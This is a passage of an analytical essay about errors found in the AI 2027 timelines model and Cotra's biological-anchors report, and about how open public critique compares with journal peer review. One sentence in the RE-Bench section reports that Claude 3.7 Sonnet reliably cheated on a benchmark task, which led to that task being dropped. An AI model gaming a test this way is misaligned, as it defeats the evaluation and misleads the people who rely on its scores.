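The total delay of 27 months includes changes that titotal and Johnson prompted and a few smaller ones that Lifland and his colleagues came up with themselves. At least 17 of those months came before titotal's critique, since Lifland and Jurkovic list a median of 2029 for the May 2025 update, which still contained the bug. That update changed the growth curve and replaced the simple speed-up calculation with a more complicated one that also tracks the research workforce and the stock of past research. Titotal did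 not examine the new equations because Lifland had not yet explained most of them.

The median wait for a superhuman coder, measured from April 2025, almost doubled from 28 months to 55. A forecast that moves this far when its authors address a few criticisms was too imprecise to support a particular year. But the corrected model still gave almost a one-in-three chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so Lifland could reasonably keep calling that a serious possibility.

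Lifland's view of how much the critique mattered changed over the following months. In June 2025, he wrote in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo that titotal's arguments were not strong enough "to significantly move our overall median". The comment listed three mistakes titotal had found, but not the bug. Lifland said they had not looked closely at the section on research speed-ups and probably would not get to it, but the effect of the speed-ups seemed intuitively reasonable to him. He later edited the comment to say that the changes might move the median significantly.

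By December, he and his colleagues had traced the strange backcast to the bug. They called the combined change in the dates substantial, but still disagreed with most of titotal's criticisms and denied that the model was bad. They argued that large revisions are normal in such a young field and gave the correction to Davidson's model as an example.

The June statement was about Lifland's overall median, which also allowed for factors outside the two methods, so a nine-month error in one method would not necessarily have changed it much. But he judged the critique's effect before checking the section of it that led to the largest direct correction.

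### The forecasts in 2026

At the start of 2026, Lifland's median was late 2030 using the replacement model and mid-2032 after his adjustments. These dates are for an automated coder, which does not have to be as fast or as cheap as a superhuman coder. The superhuman coder therefore seems to be the harder milestone, and Lifland's dates for it would presumably have been later.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the forecasters' medians in April 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and Lifland all moved their medians later, towards FutureSearch's more cautious forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in the first quarter of 2026. FutureSearch labels the milestone as a superhuman coder throughout, but the AI Futures Project had changed its milestone by January 2026. The April 2025 medians may therefore not be strictly comparable with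 the later ones.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, also forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. Each forecaster combined three methods of estimating the date, using their own weights. The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns. The update also estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the estimated pace, the wait would be 26 to 33 months, which puts the arrival between mid-2027 and the start of 2028. This assumes the relative pace stays the same. If AI help with research also arrives late, the scenario's later and faster stages could slip by more.

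## Figures and text that did not match the AI 2027 model

A widely shared graph of the AI 2027 forecast did not come from the timelines model. The graph appears on the scenario's website in a box titled "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". Its curve runs past the time horizons of earlier AI systems and climbs steeply into 2027. Scott Alexander, who wrote up the scenario, and Daniel Kokotajlo later posted versions with newer AI systems added. By June 2025 titotal had found most of the graph's defects, and some months later Lifland and his colleagues found another, a coding mistake.

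### The defects and their corrections

| Defect | What happened next |
|---|---|
| The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15 | Later versions had the right value, as the website has since July 2025 |
| It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 | A later version included them by June 2025 |
| One version that Alexander posted mislabelled 50% time horizons as 80% | Alexander corrected the label after titotal told him |
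| The curve was not a run of the model | Lifland acknowledged this in June 2025, and by December the group had made a revised graph with real runs added |
| According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier, but the model used 10% | In December the group explained the 15% as part of a simplified version of the model |
| The code applied the 15% to the wrong quantity | The group disclosed this in December 2025 |

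The point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one doubling too high, but this was only a plotting mistake. The simulations started from the correct value of 15 minutes, which AI Futures Project also gave in its blog post on time horizons.

The group told titotal that it had left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their time horizons were too short to be meaningful. He did not see why GPT-3's 2 seconds should be meaningless when GPT-3.5's 8 seconds were not, and he noted that the curve looked worse with the two points included. The group's doubts about METR's earliest measurements are a reason to give those points less weight, but not to leave them off the graph without telling readers.

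titotal's main complaint was that nobody could tell what the curve represented. The graph did not identify a forecaster, a method or any parameters. Lifland told him it was meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then compared it with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, and agreed that it was not representative of them. In December he explained that plotting a real run had been on his to-do list, but he had run out of time before publication.

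The 15% is easier to defend than the rest. The drawn curve left out the research speed-ups, and the group said a higher percentage could be seen as a crude way of allowing for them. By a rough calculation without speed-ups, Lifland's threshold is 37 months away at 10% and 28 months away at 15%. Adding the speed-ups to the 10% version, with the corrected formula, gives about 24 months. So 15% was a reasonable substitute, but the caption and the write-up gave different numbers without explaining why.

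Lifland and his colleagues thought titotal exaggerated the importance of these mismatches. They said the graph was not presented as output from the timelines model. They also said most people who saw it on Twitter had never heard of that model, so these viewers would have taken it as the rough path of AI progress in the scenario, as the group intended. That reading is plausible for Twitter but less so for the website, where the box is titled as an explanation of the forecast. The group agreed that the text there had been unclear.

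### The coding mistake in the curve

The group intended each doubling of the time horizon to take 15% less time than the one before. Instead, the code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon take 15% less time. It used this function, where t is time and y is the height of the curve on the graph's logarithmic axis:

y = e^(0.395 × t^1.15)

On a logarithmic axis, steady doubling is a straight line. Here the height itself grows slightly faster than exponentially, which is a much stronger kind of acceleration than the caption described. (The function also reproduces the 15% rule only approximately, but the group found that this made little difference.)

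Doubling a logarithm squares the original number. For example, a time horizon of 8 seconds is 2^3 seconds. Doubling the exponent gives 2^6, or 64 seconds, then 2^12, or 68 minutes, and then 2^24, or 2.3 working years. Going from 8 seconds to 2.3 working years therefore takes 21 doublings of the time horizon but only three of its logarithm.

The mistake changes the curve's path more than its end point, because the group had chosen the curve to reach a superhuman coder at about the right time for the scenario. Suppose two curves both start at a time horizon of 8 seconds and reach 2.3 working years on the same day. If each doubling of the horizon takes 15% less time than the last, the curve is 79% of the way through the period when it reaches 68 minutes. If the 15% applies to doublings of the logarithm, it is 72% of the way through. Over five years, the mistaken curve would reach 68 minutes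 about four and a half months early.

The group found the same pattern when it compared the published curve with real runs. The published curve was at the edge of the model's range. It grew much faster in 2025 but reached a similar level at the start of 2027. The curve the group had meant to draw was more typical of the model, though still somewhat higher in 2025 than a central run.

titotal had noticed a symptom of this mistake. Reading times off the graph, he found that going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, while going from 16 to 30 seconds took only a year. That is a drop of about a third, far more than 15%. He took this as evidence that the curve was not the model's superexponential curve without research speed-ups, which was correct. But he didn't identify the cause, which he could hardly have done from the model's code because the graph was not in it.

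### Whether the graph understated the case

Alexander and Kokotajlo had both used the graph to interpret new results. Alexander wrote that the time horizons of OpenAI's newest models fell on the faster curve the group had predicted, rather than on METR's seven-month trend. Kokotajlo thought it was much too early to tell, but described the new data as consistent with AI 2027's "controversial superexponential prediction". titotal objected that matching this curve was not evidence for the model, because the model had not produced the curve.

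Lifland and his colleagues replied in December that the mistake had made the new results look like weaker evidence for an early date. The published curve is higher in 2025 than a central run of the model, so an AI system that lands on the curve is ahead of the model.

That is correct if the question is how soon a superhuman coder will arrive. But Alexander had presented the results as support for a prediction, and that prediction was less accurate if the results were well above the model's central run than if they had matched it. The same data can make short timelines more likely and also show that the model was wrong about 2025.

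The argument is stronger for GPT-5. For August 2025, the model's central values give an 80% time horizon of about 29 minutes, even without research speed-ups. GPT-5's time horizon was 26 minutes, slightly below that figure, and would have been further below the published curve. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would therefore have thought it less accurate than it was.

The graph made the forecast appear to fit earlier AI systems better than it did. It showed a different curve from the model's superexponential runs and originally left out two points that fitted that curve poorly. The runs themselves fitted the past badly, mostly because of the bug in the research speed-up factor.

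The group also conceded that the new results were only minor evidence, mostly about how fast time horizons were doubling. The results gave little evidence about whether each doubling was taking less time than the last, which was the controversial part of the prediction.

### The RE-Bench curve that the simulation did not use

Lifland's preferred method begins by forecasting when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best human. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the benchmark's seven tasks. They dropped one because AI systems could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The best AI score on the remaining five was about 0.6.

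AI 2027 fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time. This is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. It is hard to estimate the ceiling from data on the early part of the curve. When titotal let a program choose the ceiling, the fitted curve implied that AI had almost reached its maximum score, which he did not believe either.

Lifland and Jurkovic instead assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Lifland defended this as better than not fitting a curve at all. He thought a fitted maximum of 0.5 made no sense when METR's reference solutions score 1.0. He was right to reject titotal's fit, but 2.0 is high, since the write-up itself cites estimated ceilings for the individual tasks that average 1.67. At the same steepness, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1.67 takes about 40% longer to go from 0.6 to 1.5 than one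 with a ceiling of 2.0. Refitting the curve to the data would make it steeper and offset part of this delay.

According to the original write-up, changing the ceiling did not affect the forecast much. titotal pointed out that the authors had only tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. In December 2025 the authors added the words "within this range". Even within that range, changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by around half a year, which is a lot for a curve whose 80% interval was only about a year.

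None of these choices entered the simulation directly. The program contains no calculation based on RE-Bench scores. It draws the date from a range that each forecaster entered:

| Basis | 80% interval for reaching a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal originally called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up, because he thought the authors had never mentioned the ranges they entered. In fact they had listed them in a table in the RE-Bench section, while he had been looking at a later summary. He added a correction and apologised for calling it a falsehood. But he still thought readers would come away believing that the curve's output went into the simulation.

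Lifland and his colleagues replied that the write-up had explained the adjustment directly below the forecasts. They also noted that the forecasters gave different dates, which would have been impossible if the dates had come from the curve alone. A careful reader could have worked out that the dates were partly based on judgement.

However, the explanation does not fit all of the dates. The authors had written that the curve probably overestimated progress slightly, since METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025, which is a reason to choose later dates than the curve's. Lifland's range does extend much later, and he has since said that he thought the curve allowed for too little uncertainty. But Jurkovic's range starts and ends earlier than the curve's, and the RE-Bench section gives no reason for that.

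In their December reply, the authors said they had added a sentence describing the forecasts as "informed by but not only derived from" the curve. A copy of the write-up that includes their other December corrections does not contain that sentence. The authors also largely agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench section had no real purpose, which they blamed partly on a lack of time.

The authors also made two smaller edits to clear up similar confusions. They had called some runs "exponential", although time horizons in those runs grow faster than exponentially once AI starts to speed up research. They now specify that the label applies before that effect. They had also described the doubling time as an estimate for March 2025, but the program used it as a long-term trend, and they clarified this.

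titotal had accused the write-up of misrepresenting the code outright. The authors denied this but agreed that several passages were unclear. For RE-Bench, their description is closer to the truth, since the ranges were in the write-up all along. But a reader who saw a fitted curve and a page of reasoning about its ceiling would naturally have given the data more credit for the forecast than they deserved.

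### Davies's charge about the citations

In *The AI 2027 report is not backed up by evidence*, Oscar Davies claimed that the scenario repeatedly cites research that does not support its predictions. He was criticizing the narrative and its notes rather than the timelines model. Two of his examples are specific enough to compare with passages from the cited papers.

The first concerns iterated distillation and amplification, a training method in which an AI solves a hard problem by splitting it into easier parts, and then learns to produce the combined answer directly. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain gets huge returns from the method in early 2027. A box about the method opens with the sentence "Self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes before", which links to the paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

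Davies quotes several passages that limit the paper's claims. The paper tested its method on five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and left a convincing demonstration on complex real-world tasks to future work. Davies is right that this is not even a minor success in general intelligence. The paper would have better supported a later sentence in the box, about early versions of the method working on problems with clear answers.

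But Davies also treats the paper as the authors' evidence that AI will soon be able to judge more subjective work, such as the quality of a finished product. That claim comes several sentences after the link to the paper and describes the imagined situation in 2027. Davies can fairly complain that the authors gave no evidence for this step, which matters a great deal to the story, but that omission does not misrepresent the paper.

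His second example, in *Mistakes in AI 2027 part 2*, is weaker. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses "techniques that utilize AIs to train other AIs" to make its model memorise a set of written rules and learn to reason about them. A note after the quotation cites Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI. Davies objects that the paper contains no evidence that AI can reason. He adds that humans are indirectly doing the training, because the AI that supplies the feedback has learned from human preferences.

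The passage he quotes to support this describes an older method that typically needs tens of thousands of human preference labels. The paper's own method replaces the human labels for harmful answers with judgements from an AI that follows a short list of written principles. People still write the principles, but one AI does help to train another, which is all the note needs to support. In the story, the model learns to reason about its rules.

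Davies claimed to have found such mistakes in every relevant instance. His first example shows a real overstatement, but his second mostly depends on assuming that a citation supports more than the words it follows. His post was unpopular on LessWrong, and he reported there that the forum had restricted his account because of negative votes. The timelines model used no numbers from either disputed citation, so correcting them would not have changed its dates.

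## How open critique compares with refereeing

If Cotra or Lifland and Jurkovic had submitted their models to a journal, an editor would have asked a few experts to look for mistakes before publication. Researchers have tested how well such referees do, mainly in medicine and machine learning. There is far less evidence about public critics, mostly from individual cases like these two.

### How many planted errors referees catch

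The most direct test of refereeing is to put known errors into a manuscript and count how many the referees report. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight. Smith (1997), then the BMJ's editor, reports in his editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

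In the trial, some reviewers did not know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition changed the number of weaknesses they found.

A larger trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the total. Some reviewers took a short training course between papers, but the training made little difference.

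Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

Journals usually ask more than one referee. If three referees each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 1 − 0.71³, or 64%, of the errors, on average. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are much harder to see than others and all three referees may miss the same ones.

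### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. As in 2014, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

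These figures measure agreement about which papers to accept, not success at finding mistakes. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the committees' senior members about the disputed papers, 48% of the answers described a borderline case with no real disagreement. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The conference accepted a disputed paper unless one committee had found a fatal flaw, and it rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers (about 2%) for that reason. Both committees may have missed flaws in other papers.

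For a report as disputed as Cotra's, the experiments suggest that acceptance would have depended heavily on which referees the editor chose.

### Errors in accepted papers

Many mistakes survive refereeing. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an automated checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that looks for clearly verifiable mistakes, such as errors in formulas, calculations, figures and tables. It found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. At ICLR, another large conference, the average rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. In the journal TMLR, it rose from 5.0 in 2022 and 2023 to 5.5 in 2025.

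Many of these mistakes are probably harmless, but the checker also flagged some that could affect how readers interpret the results. The counts depend on the checker's accuracy, and the increase could partly reflect longer papers. Still, the slips in Cotra's text, such as a parameter count that does not match her answer, would not have been unusual in a refereed paper.

### Whether referees run code

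The bug in the AI 2027 speed-up formula was in the program, and the write-up did not state the formula, so a referee who read only the write-up could not have seen the bug. In *Peer review*, written after he left the BMJ, Smith (2006) called reviews that repeat a paper's analyses and check its raw data "vanishingly rare". The BMJ reserved the right to ask authors for their data, but asked only once or twice and found the checking difficult and expensive.

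Machine-learning referees do not usually run code either. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) argues that they rarely have time to set up the software, run the experiments and verify every claim. *Position* (2026) examined 48 reviews of 16 submissions that included code. Only two reviewers mentioned the code, and both said only that they appreciated it. The sample is small and, as the paper acknowledges, limited in topic.

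*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) provides some evidence of greater interest in code. It reports that thousands of NeurIPS 2019 reviewers said they had consulted the code or wished to. But this figure includes reviewers who only wished to, and reading a program is much less work than running it.

The 2021 NeurIPS review form, which Beygelzimer and colleagues reproduce, asked reviewers how many hours they had spent but not whether they had run any code. Reviewers could rate themselves "fairly confident", and the form's description of that rating said that they had not carefully checked the mathematics.

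*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), which considers how AI agents could help check submissions, notes that a conference may not have the resources to run all the code. This is an obstacle for papers that train large neural networks, but it would not have been one for the AI 2027 model, whose program has only about 300 lines.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* proposes that conferences use an AI system to run the code and compare the results with the authors' claims before referees see the paper. This check might have missed the speed-up bug, because Lifland and Jurkovic had not written down a formula for the system to compare with the program. But a referee could have asked them for one, and writing it out might have led them to notice that the program didn't match it.

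### METR's correction of its time horizons

Both sides of the AI 2027 dispute relied on METR's time-horizon paper of March 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic built their model on it. In June 2025 titotal noted that the paper had not yet gone through peer review and that nobody had replicated it.

METR corrected its analysis in March 2026 and lowered some recent time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every 4.5 months, it delays a milestone by roughly six weeks, compared with nine months for the speed-up bug. The correction matters more for estimating the shape of the growth curve, which is sensitive to small differences.

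METR's correction is weak evidence about refereeing. The paper had no referees when the forecasters started using it. If referees approved a later version, the correction would count against them only if they had examined the part of the analysis that METR changed. The correction is slightly better evidence about open critique, because the graph's recent values still needed correcting after people had spent a year refitting it and arguing about it in public.

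### The main errors in the two models

The table lists the main problems that critics or authors identified in two timeline models, Cotra's (September 2020) and the AI 2027 model (April 2025). Some of the structural problems are still disputed.

| Problem | Kind | Who found it | Time after publication | Effect on the date | Needed the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors: growth rates too low | Wrong input | Cotra called her algorithm estimate weak, Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn doubted it, and Crox applied newer data | Over 4 years until the newer data | 5 to 6 years earlier in Davidson's successor model | No |
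| Biological anchors: short training horizons get no likelier over time | Structure | Cotra | Disclosed at release | Earlier, by an unknown amount | No |
| Biological anchors: single values for uncertain growth rates | Structure | Hobbhahn | About 2 years | More probability on early dates | No |
| Biological anchors: no environment in the evolution anchor | Structure | Lin and Sempere | By 2023 | Negligible | No |
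| AI 2027: wrong speed-up formula | Coding mistake | titotal found the symptom, Lifland and colleagues the cause | Under 3 months for the symptom, 8 for the cause | 9 months later | Yes |
| AI 2027: some help from AI tools counted twice | Wrong input | Lifland and colleagues | 8 months | 3 to 4 months later in a simplified example | Yes |
| AI 2027: accelerating curve barely responds to the starting horizon | Structure, disputed | A Reddit user and Johnson | Under 3 months | Not measured separately | No, but running it made the problem obvious |
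| AI 2027: shrinking release delays cited as evidence of acceleration | Faulty argument | titotal | Under 3 months | None | No |
| AI 2027: public graph not produced by the model | Misleading figure | titotal | Under 3 months | None | Yes, to compare it with real runs |
| AI 2027: 15% rule applied to the wrong quantity in the graph | Coding mistake | Lifland and colleagues | 8 months | None | Yes, but it was not in the published program |

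The two errors with the largest measured effects would have needed different kinds of checking. Correcting Cotra's growth rates required collecting better data, much of which did not exist in 2020. A referee could have asked her to spend more time on algorithmic progress, but probably could not have supplied the right number. The speed-up bug was there from the start, and anyone who ran the program backwards could have seen its effects.

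Referees commonly ask for a model to be compared with past data, and a referee would not have needed to run the comparison personally. Lifland and his colleagues have said they would have found the bug if they had made this comparison before publishing. An editor could have made publication conditional on it. This is probably the strongest argument that refereeing would have improved the AI 2027 model, and it does not depend on referees being especially good at spotting errors.

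Open critique had the advantage of speed in this case. NeurIPS took four months to review its 2021 submissions, from May to September, and Smith says many journals take more than a year. Lifland's time-horizon method originally gave a median only 28 months after publication. A year of review would have taken over 40% of that time, though a smaller share of the time until his overall median of 2030. Titotal published a critique within three months, although Lifland and his colleagues took another six months to find the cause of the strange backcast.

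### What the early readers and the public critic missed

AI 2027 had hundreds of reviewers before publication, according to its website, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was involved in the project, described it as the most intensely reviewed large piece of writing he had seen. Reviewers mostly focused on the scenario, however. A member of the AI 2027 team later said they had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but almost none of them seemed to have looked at it.

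The team did ask a few people to review the timelines forecast specifically, most notably forecasters at FutureSearch, which then became a co-author. It mainly wanted their estimates for the inputs and did not ask for comments on the model's structure. None of these readers raised the criticisms that titotal later made. The team member estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

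The number of reviewers is weak evidence of how well anybody checked a particular part. Titotal remarked that some of the hundreds of reviewers had seen only bits of the text. The team replied that the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said he had read a little piece of the draft, had received the full website. Marcus could have read the rest, but giving reviewers the full text doesn't ensure that they check it.

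Cotra's report also had early reviewers, and one LessWrong commenter suspected that it had received better feedback than AI 2027. The published report still used a rate of algorithmic progress far below later estimates.

Titotal overlooked errors too, including the missing subtraction behind the strange backcast, the double counting of help from AI tools, and the mistake in the graph's code. His reconstruction of past time horizons also seems to have been flawed. When Lifland and his colleagues repeated it, the exponential curve fitted the data substantially better than in his version, and the accelerating curve slightly worse. They used Lifland's inputs instead of Jurkovic's, but found that the two sets give similar curves. Titotal also mostly used the forecasters' central values instead of the full random simulation, but they found that this simplification had little effect on the median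 date.

His critique was useful despite these misses, because it showed that the model gave implausible results for the past and so gave the authors a specific problem to trace. They were better placed than he was to find the cause, since they knew what they had meant to compute. Referees and authors often divide the work in the same way, but an editor would have required an answer before publication.

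### Why open critique worked here

Public code helped the critics most. The Reddit user, Johnson and titotal could all change the inputs and see how the results changed, and titotal published the code for his own graphs so others could check them. Inviting comments alone often achieves less. In 1997 Smith described an experiment at the *Medical Journal of Australia*, which put accepted papers and their reviews online about two months before printing them and asked readers to comment. Everybody involved liked the experiment, but few papers changed.

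The Cochrane Collaboration, which prepares reviews of medical evidence, had more success. It posted its research plans online and altered some of them in response to comments. It also expected its contributors to update their finished reviews when somebody made an important criticism. Lifland and his colleagues had no such obligation, but they also edited their write-up, marked many of the changes and used some of the criticisms in their replacement model.

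They had also advertised payments for criticism, and gave titotal and Johnson $500 each. Such payments give outsiders a reason to look for faults and show that the authors want criticism, but they are small compared with the work involved. Titotal wrote his critique in his spare time, and it was almost as long as the original write-up, with about a dozen new graphs. If it took him 50 hours, he earned $10 an hour. Money was probably not his main reason, since he says he looked into the model because AI 2027 kept spreading.

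Refereeing also relies on unpaid work. NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021 and paid none of them. Smith estimated in 2006 that peer review cost the BMJ about £100 for each submission, but closer to £1,000 for one that went through the whole process. The AI Futures Project spent $1,000 on two critiques that helped move one of its median dates more than two years later. That was good value by comparison, but only because the critics did so much work for little pay.

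Contact before publication reduced misunderstandings. Titotal corresponded with the authors, and Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms at that stage and promised several changes. A mistaken charge about the RE-Bench ranges still appeared in the published article, but titotal corrected it when the authors objected. He had also warned readers that blog posts are "error-ridden by default".

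### Where it fell short

Nobody could compel the authors to answer every point. In his June 2025 reply, Lifland skipped the section on research speed-ups, which contained the evidence of the bug, and a full response did not appear until December. One commenter who defended peer review found the early replies unsatisfying because the authors accepted some criticisms without clearly explaining why they ignored others. The December response went through the criticisms one by one, much as authors reply to referees, but by then the forecast had been public for eight months.

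The authors could also decide for themselves what counted as an adequate correction. They agreed to clarify the write-up in several places but continued to defend the accelerating curve. An editor might have asked for a better justification before accepting the curve, or might equally have forced them to adopt a more conventional one that proved worse. In the second case, the original forecast would never have appeared in the authors' own terms.

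Open critique also depends on who happens to be interested. Titotal chose one of the five research appendices that accompanied AI 2027. The team member who described the early reviews said that the takeoff model, which forecasts how quickly AI improves once a superhuman coder exists, was more important but had received much less attention. Commenters suggested that the timelines model may have drawn more attention because it had more obvious mistakes and because its early date was the scenario's most striking claim.

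Outsiders chose what to check according to their own interests. The authors could not assign anyone to the parts that most needed checking, whereas an editor can at least ask a referee to look at them. Revisions had the same problem. titotal did not examine the new equations in the May 2025 update and was reluctant to review the replacement model, whereas referees normally see a revised paper before the editor accepts it.

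The economist Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique excellent and took it as support for his long-standing view that arguments about AI catastrophe need traditional peer review and formal modelling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote, adding that traditional peer review was completely broken in this field.

The commenter who defended peer review answered that referees, anonymous experts chosen by an independent editor, would have given the authors similar feedback before publication, when they could still use it. Refereeing would not have prevented titotal or anyone else from criticizing the model afterwards.

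Mowshowitz was right that the public criticism was more thorough than most referees' reports. Few referees would have derived the growth curve, rerun the program and written an article of that length. But he could not have guaranteed that anyone would write it. The planted-error trials suggest that refereeing catches a modest share of errors quite reliably, whereas open critique can catch many errors in a famous model but may find none if the model is obscure.

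Smith suggested that the best system might be a quick, light peer review followed by criticism from the wider world. For a timeline model, reviewers could ask for the equations, a backcast and a sensitivity analysis. Such a review would have addressed the worst coding error in AI 2027 without a year's delay.

### The dispute over titotal's title

Mowshowitz thanked titotal for *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and praised its substance, but objected to the word "bad" in the title and to similar remarks in the text. He thought readers would have understood that titotal strongly disagreed without that word. He also complained that titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of a physics model, and listed other headlines from titotal's blog to suggest that titotal had a general quarrel with people worried about AI.

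Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, usually prefers people not to call things bad, but he defended the use of "bad" in the title of Titotal's critique. He pointed out that many people read only the title. Titotal had already discussed the model with its authors in private and wanted to tell a wider audience that it did not deserve its prestige. Mowshowitz replied that the title was effective if the goal was to lower the model's status, but that he would have hoped for a different goal.

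Another commenter called this "an isolated demand for rigor", because Mowshowitz had not objected when AI 2027 tried to raise the status of short timelines with a gripping story and a large media campaign. The commenter did not mind either side seeking influence, but thought the same standard should apply to both.

Habryka disagreed, arguing that AI 2027 had tried to be persuasive only to the extent that its claims were true, and had done nothing as crude as calling an opposing view bad in a headline. The commenter answered that storytelling can make a false claim as compelling as a true one, and that titotal's technical argument, published on specialist forums, seemed less manipulative.

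Others debated whether such titles break a useful norm. One person preferred something like "AI 2027's Graphs Are Made Up And Unjustified", because it makes a specific claim that readers can check. Several replied that the graphs were only a small part of the article, so this title would have been less accurate. They also found equally harsh titles by respected bloggers. The commenter who had accused Mowshowitz of a double standard was partly persuaded that the norm limits hostility, but worried that it also discourages criticism from outsiders.

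That worry seems justified, because a public critic has to attract readers, while referees' reports go to people who have to read them. The NeurIPS committees also worked confidentially until the conference had made its decisions. With a milder title, titotal might have had fewer readers, and the authors might have felt less pressure to answer. But people who read only the headline saw the verdict "bad" without a reason for it.

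There is little sign that the title did much harm to the exchange itself. The authors thanked titotal, paid him and corrected mistakes, while disputing his overall verdict. Their failure in June to examine his backcast of research speed-ups did more harm, and Lifland did not blame the title for it.

### Limits of the comparison

The two cases are unrepresentative of informally published forecasts because their fame attracted the detailed criticism that exposed their errors. John Crox's update to Davidson's model received little notice when it appeared. If it has received little scrutiny since, a short list of known errors would not mean that it is more accurate.

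Nobody knows how many errors remain in either model, so the share that public critics of AI 2027 caught can't be compared with the 25% to 33% that BMJ reviewers typically found. The researchers in the medical trials knew the total because they had inserted the errors themselves. Planted errors in a medical paper may also be easier or harder to notice than unplanned mistakes in a forecasting program.

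If two critics work independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose one finds eight errors and the other finds six, with three on both lists. The second critic found three-eighths of the first one's errors, so the second critic's six may be about three-eighths of the total, which would then be 16. This does not work if the critics read each other's work, and Titotal credited the Reddit user's nanosecond test with inspiring part of his analysis. Some errors are also easier for everyone to find, which would make the estimate too low.

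There is also no refereed version of either model to compare with the published one. In 1997 Smith complained that nobody had tested peer review against publishing papers and letting readers sort the good from the bad through their letters. A forecasting group could run a small version of that test by paying several referees to examine a new model, keeping their reports sealed while the public criticizes it, and then comparing the two lists of errors. The referees would need access to the code, and the group would have to repeat the exercise with several models, including some that few people would otherwise read.

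## Whether the reports were given more authority than their checking justified

Most people who relied on these forecasts had not checked them and could not easily have done so. They depended on how the authors, journalists and other researchers described the results. A description gives a forecast too much authority if it presents a figure as established without mentioning that the source was a draft, that its authors were very uncertain, or that they have since corrected the figure.

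### How widely people read and used them

AI 2027 quickly reached a large audience. A few weeks after publication, AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Members of the team had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation. Kokotajlo had appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on the broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

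These figures describe the audience for the scenario. Lifland and his colleagues later said that the scenario had gone viral but the timelines model had not. That is probably right, but the model could still make the scenario more convincing to people who never opened the model itself. The website advertised "detailed research supporting these predictions", and the timelines model was part of that research.

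Cotra's report had a smaller audience with more direct control over money. Open Philanthropy had wanted it to help decide how much to spend on AI risk, and Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, rated it highly. This shows that the foundation took the report seriously, but not which grants it would have made differently without it. A critic on LessWrong thought the report had probably made the policies of effective altruists worse, but did not name any decision that it had changed. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders.)

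Cotra's framework influenced people who rejected her numbers. According to the same LessWrong critic, Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation required. Kokotajlo has said that the team's first practice scenario, which it mostly scrapped, used a simplified version of Davidson's successor to Cotra's model.

### How other publications described them

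The table applies the test to three descriptions of each report.

| Source | Report | Description | Does it overstate the report's authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
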